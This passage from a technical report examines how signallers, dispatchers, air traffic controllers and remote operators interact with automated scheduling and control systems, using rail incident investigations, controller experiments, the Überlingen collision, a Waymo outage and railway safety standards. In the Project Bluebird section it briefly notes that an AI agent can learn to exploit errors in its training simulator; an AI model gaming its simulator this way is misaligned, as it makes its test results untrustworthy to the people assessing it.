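The best evidence that waiting encouraged misuse comes from two hours of observation by RAIB one evening in September 2013, after Network Rail had told signallers to use the correct settings. Of the 56 people RAIB saw use the crossing, seven crossed on red, all during the longest closure, which lasted 4 minutes 39 seconds while two trains passed. Four crossed after 70 seconds, and the other three immediately after the first train. These observations fit the explanation, but they include only one long closure on one evening.

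RAIB cites a 1987 European study in which 18 per cent of pedestrians crossed a road on red when the wait was under 30 seconds, and 38 per cent did when it was 40 to 60 seconds. If people behave similarly at railway crossings, even the intended 40-second warning was long enough to tempt many of them to cross.

Switching ARS off would not have solved the problem, because the signallers' choice of setting added more time than ARS did. RAIB estimates that the crossing had been closed for about 41 per cent of the time in the busiest hours. A signaller working by hand could achieve the 44-second closure only by choosing the right setting and setting the route before the train reached the platform, and would first have needed to be told why this mattered.

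### A crossing in the wrong place

A person following the correct procedure can still make a dangerous decision if the screen is wrong. RAIB's *Dangerous occurrence at Lindridge Farm user worked crossing* (2013) describes such a case in Leicestershire on 22 March 2012. A motorist telephoned the signaller for permission to cross the line. The signaller's screen wrongly showed that a train had already passed the crossing, so the signaller gave permission. The motorist opened the near gate and walked across to open the far one, then saw the train approaching.

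The screen had shown the crossing on the wrong section of track for eleven weeks, since Network Rail moved control of the line from Leicester to a new centre. During that project, someone redrew a signalling plan and gave a track circuit the wrong name. Staff copied the error into a second plan, which they used to check the design of the new screen. When the screen and the plan disagreed, they moved the crossing on the screen to match the plan.

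The check therefore introduced the error in the crossing's location. Comparing two documents shows only whether they agree, and people tend to trust the one they are checking against. A visit to the crossing would have shown which document was right.

RAIB recommended comparing new screens with the old ones they replace. This would probably have exposed the error at Lindridge Farm, but it would have missed errors at two other crossings, which were also misplaced on the old panel at Leicester.

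The mistake did not involve automated decisions, but it matters for reschedulers because they also need a map of the railway. If engineers built that map from the same faulty plan, it would match the signaller's screen even though both were wrong.

### Speed limits lost in a restart

On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, the European Train Control System (ETCS) sends drivers their speed limits by radio, and no trackside signs show temporary limits. In October 2017, seven temporary limits were in force, all on the approach to level crossings where users needed more time to see a train coming.

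Just after 11 pm on 19 October, equipment on a train requested a section of track that the train had already given up to another train. The Radio Block Centre, which issues movement authorities, restarted itself as a precaution. A second computer should then have sent it the temporary speed limits, but they did not arrive. The signallers' screen showed all seven limits as correctly applied, so the staff allowed trains to run again.

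Three trains ran on the affected line the next morning without their drivers reporting a problem. The fourth driver passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, then reported that the information on the cab display was wrong. Nobody was hurt, but a train that takes 20 seconds to reach a crossing at 30 km/h takes only 7.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

ETCS includes automatic train protection, but this enforces only the limits it receives. It therefore depends on correct data, some of which comes from control room staff. The case weakens the argument that a scheduling mistake is safe because a separate protection layer will catch it.

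The system's designer, Ansaldo STS, had intended signallers to catch a loss of speed limits by checking the screen. However, a single software failure could affect both the transfer of the speed limits and the display, so the check added no protection against that failure.

Network Rail and an independent safety assessor had reviewed the design documents without noticing that the documents did not specify how to ensure the display was correct. Part of the safety justification came from another project that was still in development. That project's engineers later made changes that happened to reduce the problem, but the Cambrian system did not receive those changes.

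RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, drew a wider lesson about combining "black boxes" whose workings the buyer may not fully know. Each may work well enough alone, but engineers also have to find out how they behave together and with their users. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) reports that the regulator closed the last two of RAIB's five recommendations in March 2024.

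The driver noticed a problem that the signallers' check had missed because the driver had a separate source of information. British drivers must read weekly notices that list temporary speed restrictions, so they can notice when the cab display does not match. But three of the four drivers did not report a problem, so this safeguard is weak on its own.

### A late train through a worksite

Automatic route setting can also send a train where staff no longer expect one. The Japan Transport Safety Board's case summary *線路閉鎖工事の着手承認を受けて作業中、工事区間を列車が走行した* describes such a case on 17 June 2010. The railway's traffic control system set routes automatically from the timetable, while controllers approved track work by telephone.

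At about 00:02, a loose part caused a track-circuit fault that stopped the last train of the night. Further along the line, a track crew was due to get approval to start work at 00:25. Its leader telephoned the control centre for approval at 00:28, although the delayed train had not yet passed. A controller glanced at the panel, did not check the timetable for the section, and approved the work. The rules required the chief controller's agreement, but the chief was dealing with the fault and the controller did not want to interrupt.

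The fault then cleared by itself. The train left at about 00:33 with a proceed signal, and the crew started work two minutes later. At about 00:41, the train ran through the worksite. One of the workers had heard a nearby level crossing alarm and warned the others by radio, so they were clear of the track. JTSB notes that the workers might have noticed the train much later if the alarm had already been switched off for the work.

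The JTSB attributes the incident directly to human error, not a software fault. The software had the right train and timetable, but it showed the track as open because the promise to the track crew had been made only by telephone. This is a real case of the problem described earlier, in which a rescheduler treats a gap promised to track workers as free track.

The JTSB recommended setting the signals that protect a worksite to red before work starts, and marking the closed section so that other controllers can see it. The red signals would have stopped the train even if the controller had made the same mistake. The JTSB also suggested postponing approvals for track work while controllers are dealing with a disruption. This would delay the track crew, but it would remove a task from controllers when they are most likely to get it wrong.

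The same kind of error happens without automatic route setting. *Rail worksite near hit highlights importance of suitable procedures* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2021) describes a signaller in Sydney who routed a train through a protected worksite in October 2019 while working two panels. The signaller had a high workload and may have been tired. The signaller made the wrong routing decision, whereas in Japan a person gave the wrong permission and the automation then operated normally.

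### The blank screen on the Shinkansen

Misunderstanding what software is doing can stop a railway even when the trains are in no danger. On 17 January 2011, East Japan Railway Company (JR East) stopped every train on its five Shinkansen lines for 75 minutes after a screen in its Tokyo control centre went blank. Early news reports blamed a failure of COSMOS, the system that controls the high-speed lines. The stoppage led to 15 cancellations and delayed 124 trains, affecting at least 81,200 passengers, according to The Japan Times (2011).

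JR East published its own explanation the next day, in *２０１１年１月１５日及び１月１７日に発生した新幹線輸送障害について* (2011). Points had failed at two stations that morning. From about 8 am, controllers instructed 24 trains to wait at stations so that none would stop between stations. Each instruction affected the forecast timetable. If a train waited at platform 1, for example, COSMOS marked every later train due to use that platform that day as needing a correction. Moving the waiting train to platform 2 could remove all those marks at once.

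COSMOS counted the corrections every minute. At 8:23 there were more than 600, so it stopped displaying the forecast. JR East says its controllers then decided to stop all trains while they checked that the central computer and the stations had matching data. The forecast returned at 8:52, and by 9:15 staff had confirmed that the station equipment was working properly. They restarted three trains at 9:30 and the rest at 9:38.

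IPA's *情報処理システム高信頼化教訓集（ＩＴサービス編）*, a collection of lessons from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, describes what is clearly the same event without naming the railway. It confirms that the blank screen was part of the specification. The limit of 600 dated from when the system was first built, and three later changes had made it much easier to reach:

- The forecast had been extended from 4 hours to a full day.
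- The railway was running more trains.
- Controllers had gradually switched to a way of holding trains that produced more corrections.

The longer forecast alone could greatly increase the number of corrections. If each of the 24 waiting trains occupied a platform that three later trains an hour were due to use, the old version's 4-hour forecast would contain 24 × 12, or 288, corrections, well below the limit. With the same instructions, the new version's forecast from 8 am to midnight would contain 24 × 48, or 1,152, far above the limit.

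The Japan Times' *Bullet train information glitch* (2011) says the controllers feared that COSMOS had broken down. They had some reason to, as The Japan Times' *Bullet trains hit by glitch in main system* (2008) reported that a malfunction in the control system had stopped the same five lines for about three hours just over two years earlier. Stopping the trains was a cautious response, since the screen showed no explanation and information about the limit had not been shared, according to Matsuda and Kanazawa's *情報システムの障害状況* (2012).

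A message saying that the forecast had too many corrections to display, and that route control was still working, might have prevented the stoppage. JR East initially told controllers to clear existing corrections before entering more, but this depends on people remembering a rule while they are entering changes quickly during a disruption. The railway later changed the software to keep displaying the forecast, which is a better solution.

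Equipment that behaves unexpectedly can also contribute to physical accidents. After a passenger train derailed at Bognor Regis in October 2020, RAIB's *Passenger train derailment at Bognor Regis station* stressed that signallers need to know each location well, especially where equipment may not work as they expect.

### Five types of failure

These cases involve five types of failure. Several cases involve more than one type, because an error often becomes dangerous only when another failure hides it.

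| Type of failure | How it occurred | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent aims | At Motts Lane, signallers wanted a clear run for trains, and crossing users wanted a short wait | Measuring how long people waited |
| Hidden interaction | At Motts Lane, the delay in ARS stopped the delay in the interlocking from working | Testing both systems together with a stopping train |
| Wrong display | Lindridge Farm was on the wrong track section; the Cambrian screen showed speed limits that trains were not receiving | Comparing the screen with the track or with what trains received |
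| Misread behaviour | Shinkansen controllers feared that a display limit was a breakdown | An explanation on the screen, and practice with the limit |
| Lost or missing data | The Cambrian speed limits disappeared in a restart; in Japan, the closed track never reached the route-setting system | Checking data after a restart, and entering every closure before work starts |

These types of failure differ from the four sources of disagreement between signallers and software described earlier, because people and software can agree and both be wrong. At Lindridge Farm, the signaller accepted what the screen showed. On the Cambrian line, staff had no reason to disagree with a display that listed every speed limit. Counting how often staff override the software would not reveal either failure.

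Hazards that arise from interactions between systems are probably the hardest to find in advance. At Motts Lane, separate tests of ARS and the interlocking would have shown ARS setting the route at the programmed time and the interlocking's 75-second delay working correctly. RAIB reported that Network Rail could not say whether its design rules at the time would prevent the same conflict in a new installation. Network Rail now tells engineers who change a system that controls a level crossing to draw a diagram of all the connected systems and look for hazards in how they work together.

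Even a test of the complete system can miss a fault if it does not include the situation that triggers it. In another case in IPA's collection, the software at a terminal station kept a control signal active for a train that had already left. The next train could not get permission to enter and braked automatically outside the station. The railway had tested the system with real trains before it went into service, but had not tried that sequence of movements. The cause was an ordinary programming error, and the system failed safely. The case does not fit neatly into any of the five types.

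The classification also does not settle who or what was at fault. The first news reports of the Shinkansen stoppage called it a system failure. Matsuda and Kanazawa listed its direct cause as the mistake of entering more data than the system could handle. IPA blamed the failure to review that limit as the railway changed. All three descriptions have some basis, but the first suggests repairing the software, the second training controllers, and the third managing changes better.

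### Missing rates and prevented accidents

Case reports can show that a type of failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens. Suppose control centres with automatic route setting (ARS) had ten serious incidents in a year and those without it had five. If the centres with ARS handled four times as many trains, their incident rate per train would be half that of the others. Investigation reports describe incidents but usually omit the number of trains, routes or hours needed to calculate a rate.

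The Cambrian report states that the Radio Block Centre was restarting itself 10 to 12 times a year. At that rate, it would have restarted about 66 to 79 times between entering full service in March 2011 and the incident. One known data loss in that many restarts is frequent for a safety function. But an earlier loss could have gone unnoticed because the signallers' screen would have looked normal, and a single event is not enough to estimate a reliable rate.

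Investigators also see only some failures, because they usually start with an injury, a near miss or a large disruption. The conditions at Motts Lane had existed for years before anyone died. The incident at Lindridge Farm came to light only because a motorist saw a train and called the signaller, who did not report the incident immediately. A poor plan that makes 20 trains a few minutes late may cause more total delay than some incidents, but is unlikely to lead to an official report.

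Accidents that automation prevents are even harder to count. When ARS sets a route correctly, nobody knows whether a tired signaller would have made a mistake. Manual working has its own risks. RAIB's *Derailment at Denbigh Hall South Junction* (2026) describes a train that derailed after a signaller authorised its driver to pass a red signal. The Rule Book did not cover the exact movement, and RAIB considered it possible that training had not covered enough of what experienced signallers know.

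Removing automation can also create risks. Network Rail switched off an automatic warning system at Hockham Road level crossing after reviewing its safety documents, intending to improve the system. Road users then had to telephone the signaller for permission to cross. In 2016 a train hit a tractor there, and RAIB found that the loss of the warning lights was a factor. The decision may still have been reasonable, since a warning system that wrongly shows green could be worse than none. To judge this, Network Rail would have needed to estimate the risk with the system and the risk without it, and the collision is evidence only about the risk without it.

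Railways could collect some of the missing figures without waiting for an accident. Signalling recorders already log when crossing lights change and trains arrive, so a program could search these records for long closures. Control centres could also count restarts, missing speed limits and routes that conflict with approved track work, including errors that staff correct before a train arrives. Dividing these counts by the number of trains or restarts would give rates for manual and automated working, which railways could compare across areas with similar traffic and crossings.

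## Evidence from air traffic control and driverless road fleets

Air traffic controllers and the staff who support driverless taxis face some of the same problems as train dispatchers. They have to judge proposals from software, override the software when it is wrong, and answer its requests in time. How far their experience applies to railways depends on what a vehicle can do while people are deciding. A train can usually stop and wait safely. An aircraft has to keep flying, so a controller who rejects a proposal must quickly find another. A car can stop, but it may block the street.

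### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A dispatcher may reject a recommendation because the software solves problems differently from people. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested this with air traffic controllers by showing them their own earlier solutions disguised as machine advice. Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), describes the experiment.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, worked through two-minute traffic scenarios by hand. Each scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft at the same height. The controllers could turn an aircraft or change its speed, but not its height. Two weeks later they worked through the same scenarios with a tool that proposed a safe solution to each conflict. Half the proposals reproduced the controller's own solution, and half came from a colleague who had solved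 the conflict differently. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the entry and exit points, and controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own work.

| Proposals | Accepted | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 s |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 s |
| In heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 s |
| In light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 s |

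Controllers were clearly more willing to accept advice that matched their own way of working. Yet they rejected 64 of the 256 proposals that reproduced their own solutions, so a rejection is weak evidence that a proposal is bad. Around Frankfurt, dispatchers' decisions matched ADA-PMB's recommendations in 70 per cent of cases. Some of the other 30 per cent may likewise be ordinary variation in what dispatchers choose, which no improvement to the optimiser would remove.

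The 25 per cent figure may not carry over to other settings. The researchers told controllers that each proposal would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Dispatchers under pressure to keep trains moving might be less selective about the proposals they accept.

Traffic affected acceptance about as much as the source of the solution did. Westin suggests that controllers short of time did not fully evaluate the proposals. This did no harm in the experiment, but if some proposals had been unsafe or wasteful, accepting them this way would have been over-reliance. On a railway, a rise in acceptance during disruption does not necessarily mean that the rescheduler has become more useful.

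The experiment also compared management by consent, where unanswered proposals lapse, with management by exception, where they take effect. Controllers had 15 seconds to answer. The researchers found no difference between the two, mainly because controllers seldom let the time run out, so the result is weak evidence of how a countdown would work in a busy rail control centre.

### Why controllers disagreed with themselves

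In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied what affects acceptance of automation among 14 Swedish air traffic controllers. Each controller solved the same conflict four times by hand, with other scenarios mixed in to disguise the repetition. Ten of them solved it consistently all four times, by at least one of the researchers' definitions of consistency.

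How consistent the controllers appear depends heavily on how consistency is defined. Seven controllers always steered the aircraft they had chosen to turn behind the other one, and four always steered it in front. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller can thus keep to a general approach, such as passing behind, while varying which aircraft to turn, so a replay of last month's solution might look wrong to them. Westin and colleagues also note that some of the "own" solutions at Shannon were averages of several attempts rather than exact copies. They think inconsistency could explain the rejections, but could not confirm it.

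Another possible explanation was prejudice against machines. Five experienced controllers received proposals labelled as coming from either a controller or automation. They accepted 19 out of 20, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between the labels. Two of them said they had accepted proposals they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels.

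The other nine participants, all trainees, accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that matching increases acceptance therefore comes mostly from Shannon.

Even if the effect is real, greater acceptance does not make a proposal better. Westin warns that personalised advice can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs. Westin and colleagues suggest introducing a tool that works much as the controller does, then gradually moving it towards better solutions as trust develops. The controller would need to know about this change, because otherwise they would extend the trust they had formed in familiar advice to unfamiliar advice they had never had a chance to judge.

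Personalised advice also suits teams poorly. Air traffic controllers often work in pairs and hand over to one another, so each has to understand what the other is doing. Dispatchers hand over too, and those in Boston tried to keep daily arrangements the same whoever was on duty. A rescheduler that copied each dispatcher's style could change its plans at every shift handover. Matching the control centre's shared practice would avoid this.

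Acceptance also depends on what work the software leaves for people. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) found that air traffic controllers value automation that removes boring, standardised tasks and keeps their work mentally challenging. On the railway, ARS removes such routine tasks, but a system that turned dispatchers into passive supervisors might remove the challenging work too.

### Conflicts that the software misses

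Controllers at Shannon never had to detect a bad proposal, but an earlier American experiment included faulty automation. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that detected conflicts between aircraft in a simulated airspace where pilots and controllers shared decisions. Controllers performed better and had a lower workload with a reliable tool, but they detected one particular conflict better with no tool than with an inaccurate one.

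Such a tool could still improve performance overall even if it is occasionally wrong, since the disadvantage concerned a particular conflict. The danger is that controllers search less carefully for conflicts when they expect a warning, so a conflict the tool misses may get less attention than it would have without the tool.

False alarms may do less damage than missed conflicts, because a controller can check the two aircraft an alarm identifies but gets no prompt to check when the tool misses a conflict. Westin cites a study in which 45 per cent of a conflict detection tool's alarms were false, yet controllers kept using the tool much as before and safety did not suffer, because they checked the alarms against the raw data.

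The same difference should hold in a rail control centre. A dispatcher can look at the two trains and dismiss a conflict that the TMS has wrongly forecast, but gets no warning to check when the conflict comes from a platform closure that nobody has entered. Tests of reschedulers should therefore count missed conflicts separately from false ones, and compare the missed ones with what dispatchers detect unaided.

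### Assessing an AI agent like a trainee controller

Project Bluebird is a British research project on whether AI agents can control air traffic themselves. Its partners are NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), its core aim is to provide an environment for training and testing agents in tactical control, which means giving aircraft instructions as they fly through an area.

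The agents work in a digital twin, a simulation of a particular real system. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the version for the London Area Control Centre, which handles aircraft between airports. The twin is probabilistic, meaning that it represents uncertainty about the traffic instead of assuming that every flight follows a single predicted path. An agent that succeeds only when aircraft behave as forecast should do badly in it. Most rail simulators described earlier apply random delays or breakdowns, also to test agents under uncertainty.

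*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) is most useful to railways for its method of assessment. Researchers usually score an agent on a simplified task of their own design, but this paper adapts the framework that NATS uses to assess trainees on its Basic course, whose content follows the requirements of Britain's aviation regulator. Qualified controllers can watch the agent work on a screen and judge its competence as they would a trainee's.

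An experienced assessor can notice things that a score leaves out. Two agents might both keep every pair of aircraft the required distance apart, one with a few early turns and the other with many late corrections that pilots would find hard to follow. The industry also already accepts the controllers' standards for assessing people.

Passing the Basic course would still be a limited achievement, because it covers the fundamentals of control in less complex conditions than real operations. Human trainees go on to further training and supervised work with real traffic. A course designed for people may also not test for weaknesses that people rarely have. For example, a trainee who handles ten different scenarios well will probably cope with an eleventh that differs only slightly, but a trained model may not.

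A railway could do something similar by testing a rescheduler on the exercises it uses for trainee dispatchers, with experienced dispatchers as assessors. This would be harder than running it in Flatland and more informative, if the exercises included the phone calls and missing facts that simulators usually leave out. The railway would also have to check the simulator. Project Bluebird treats the accuracy of its digital twin as a separate problem, because an agent can learn to exploit errors in its training simulator.

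### Contradictory orders over Überlingen

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), already in use on aircraft, can issue orders that contradict an air traffic controller's. Each unit detects other aircraft nearby. When two equipped aircraft come dangerously close, their units coordinate and issue complementary orders, called resolution advisories, which the pilots carry out. For example, one crew may be told to climb and the other to descend.

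On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, under Zurich air traffic control. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last two minutes before they collided.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
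| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev continues to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
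| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down".

The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller had told only the Tupolev to descend, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, it would have passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. That would still have been a serious incident, because the controller had acted too late to keep the required separation. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both descended.

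The controller did not know about the TCAS orders and had little chance of finding out. The controller was covering two workstations with different radio frequencies because a colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years. There were only three aircraft to control, but one was a delayed Airbus approaching another airport, and a telephone fault prevented the controller from reaching that airport. Maintenance had also disabled the visual conflict alert with no indication on the screen so, as on the Cambrian line, the person relying on a safeguard had no sign that it was gone.

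### Deciding in advance whose order counts

ICAO (2002), the United Nations aviation agency, pointed out that even before the accident, its 1997 training objectives called for pilots to follow TCAS when a controller's instruction conflicted with it. But the BFU found the rules and manuals as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory.

In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two large aircraft nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS, and people on board were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the agency strengthened its procedures after the Japanese investigation, while the German investigation into Überlingen was still under way.

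The current British rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. In the meantime, the controller is not responsible for separating the affected aircraft, and resumes that responsibility only after acknowledging that the crew is returning to its original clearance.

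Automatic systems can also contradict one another. ICAO's procedures (2003) give stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings priority over TCAS.

TCAS has priority over the controller because it coordinates the two aircraft and the controller may not know that it has issued an order, not because its decisions are generally better. A dispatcher, by contrast, often has information from a telephone call that the rescheduler lacks, so a rule that always gave the software priority would discard the better information.

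A clear rule also does not guarantee that people follow it. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that in radar data from nine million flight hours, pilots followed only 38 per cent of advisories. In 58 per cent of cases they did not respond adequately or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 per cent. Slow reactions explain part of this, since compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of crews were still not flying it correctly by then. Radar data cannot show why, though some pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight and thought the advisory unnecessary.

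When instructions about whether a train may move conflict, railways can use a simpler rule, which is to obey the more restrictive one. If a signal is green and the signaller radios the driver to stop, the driver should stop. Such a rule could not have helped the Tupolev's crew, because neither climbing nor descending was the cautious choice.

But the restrictive rule does not settle disputes about the order of trains. If the rescheduler plans for train B to go first and the dispatcher wants train A, the rule holds both trains and delays everyone. The railway needs to decide in advance whose decision stands and when it expires, and make sure the other party finds out. The BFU recommended developing equipment that automatically sends TCAS advisories to the controller's workstation, instead of relying on a busy crew to report them by radio. Displaying the rescheduler's latest orders to the signaller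 would serve the same purpose.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

The controller at Überlingen was handling several tasks at once for three aircraft, but a large driverless fleet can overload the people who support it on a larger scale. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city and, at one point, left 130,000 customers without electricity, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

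The cars' software treats an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. So many requests arrived together that a backlog developed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

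The 7,000 figure shows that the cars could often cope, but not how often they failed. Working that out would require knowing how many cars stopped and for how long. A shortage of staff may also not fully explain the failures. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile phone networks, and mentions the risk of cars losing contact with remote staff. More staff would reduce a backlog of requests, but would not help cars whose requests could not get through.

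Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if staff handle each car separately. This is the road equivalent of deadlock on a railway. A remote worker could respond correctly to one car's request and still leave it stuck behind another car whose request was further down the list.

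Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. The company also began updating the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts. According to IoT Insider, it acknowledged that the event had exposed limits in procedures designed when the service was new. A check that works for a small fleet may become unworkable as the fleet grows, even if the cars and staff perform as well as before.

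In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and communications as well as traffic lights, at a time when emergency vehicles would most need clear streets.

### How a queue of checks builds up

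A calculation with invented numbers shows why a human check can work well for years and then fail within minutes. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds on average to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, requests arrive at random times and average 10 a minute.

The standard formula for such a queue, which assumes that answering times also vary at random, gives a 4 per cent chance that a car has to wait. The average wait, including cars answered immediately, is about a fifth of a second. Managers might reasonably conclude they have more staff than they need.

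| Requests per minute | Result with capacity for 20 a minute |
|---|---|
| 10 | Average wait of 0.2 seconds |
| 19 | Average wait of about 50 seconds, if this continues |
| 30 | 200 cars waiting after 20 minutes; the next car waits 10 minutes |
| 40 | 400 cars waiting after 20 minutes; the next car waits 20 minutes |

The queue grows whenever more than 20 requests arrive per minute. At 40 a minute, it grows by 20 each minute. If requests return to 10 a minute after 20 minutes, the staff can reduce the queue by only 10 a minute, so they need another 40 minutes to clear it. A 20-minute surge therefore causes an hour of delays, even though every worker answers every request correctly and at the usual speed.

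The calculation assumes that a stopped car does not affect the others. On a real street it might block them, and they might then request help too. If every two waiting cars cause one more request, each original request becomes 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 in total. A rate of 12 a minute, well within capacity, would rise to 24 once a long queue had formed, so the queue could keep growing after the surge had peaked. The size of the fleet limits the queue, because stopped cars make no new requests, but by the time that limit takes effect many cars are stopped in the road.

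Hiring enough people for the largest surge would be expensive. With 40 requests a minute, the company would need at least 21 workers to stop the queue from growing, and on an ordinary day three-quarters of them would have nothing to do. Letting one decision cover many cars would be more practical. A supervisor who knows that a whole district has lost power could confirm once that every signal there is out. The company could also take cars off the road before the queue forms, or prioritize requests from cars that are blocking others.

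### The same overload in a rail control centre

Rail disruptions also produce many requests from a common cause. One failed set of points can delay a dozen trains, each of which may conflict with several others. Answering proposals one at a time, in the order they arrive, then works poorly.

If a dispatcher needs a minute for each proposal, as in the earlier estimate for ADA-PMB, and 90 proposals arrive in an hour, the dispatcher can deal with only 60 of them. Under management by consent, the other 30 lapse or wait. Management by exception keeps trains moving by letting those 30 take effect, but this means that nobody has checked a third of the decisions.

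The dispatcher could also keep up by spending 40 seconds on each proposal instead of 60. No queue would form and every proposal would get a prompt answer, but the checks would be less thorough. The higher acceptance rate in heavy traffic at Shannon suggests this is a realistic danger. A railway that measured only response times would miss it, so tests with deliberately wrong proposals should also run at the busiest rate dispatchers are likely to face.

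Waiting trains have an advantage over driverless taxis because protection systems keep them apart and the signaller knows which section each one occupies. But a stopped train blocks the track behind it, and passengers cannot easily get off between stations. If several trains are waiting for decisions, the dispatcher should deal first with the one whose movement would free the others. A rescheduler already has the information to identify that train, so it could list the proposal for that train first.

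## Safety assurance for real-time scheduling decisions

Before a railway puts a rescheduler into service, its engineers have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The argument usually relies on the interlocking, which blocks unsafe routes whatever the software requests. If the interlocking covered every hazard, a bad plan could only cause delays, and suppliers could develop and update reschedulers far more freely than signalling equipment.

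### From hazards to a safety case

Engineers start by listing hazards, conditions that can lead to an accident, in a hazard log. For each hazard, they work out a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which the risk is still acceptable, and divide it among the functions that could cause the hazard. They use each function's share to determine its safety integrity level (SIL), following methods in *DS/EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) from CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical equipment.

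| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| Basic Integrity | 10⁻⁵ or more | 11 years or less |

Basic Integrity also covers functions unrelated to safety, according to the 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the standard for electronic signalling systems.

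Failure rates suit hardware because it breaks down at random, but software repeats the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. Engineers therefore use the safety integrity level (SIL) to decide how rigorously to specify, write and test software. CENELEC's railway software standard, *EN 50716:2023*, acknowledges that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety-related software is free of faults, even at the highest SIL.

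These standards describe a process. CENELEC's *EN 50126-1:2017/A1:2024* (2024) sets no safety targets for particular railways and no approval procedure. A 2013 EU regulation, the common safety method for risk assessment, partly fills this gap. A railway making a significant change can follow established codes of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk directly. If a single failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the design target is at most one such failure in a billion operating hours. An independent body assesses how the railway applied the method. The steps are the same for every technology, including AI.

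Comparing a new rescheduler with an existing system is less reliable if the existing system has faults. In Britain, the natural comparison is automatic route setting (ARS), and engineers who copied its behaviour could also copy the timing error that lengthened closures at Motts Lane level crossing.

The safety case brings the evidence together, and an independent assessor judges whether the system is fit for its purpose. How much of this applies to a rescheduler depends on its grade. For SIL 1 to 4, CENELEC highly recommends an independent software assessment, and the assessor also reviews the supplier's decision on whether an update is major or minor. Neither applies at Basic Integrity, so a supplier could change the weights of a rescheduler at that grade and call the change minor without a software assessor reviewing the decision.

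The new edition of EN 50129, which CENELEC approved in April 2026, adds a safety report for Basic Integrity functions. The 2018 edition remains valid in some places until May 2029. EVS, the Estonian standards body, has withdrawn the 2018 edition but notes that suppliers can still use it to show compliance with EU rail law until the official list of standards changes.

### What the software standard allows AI to do

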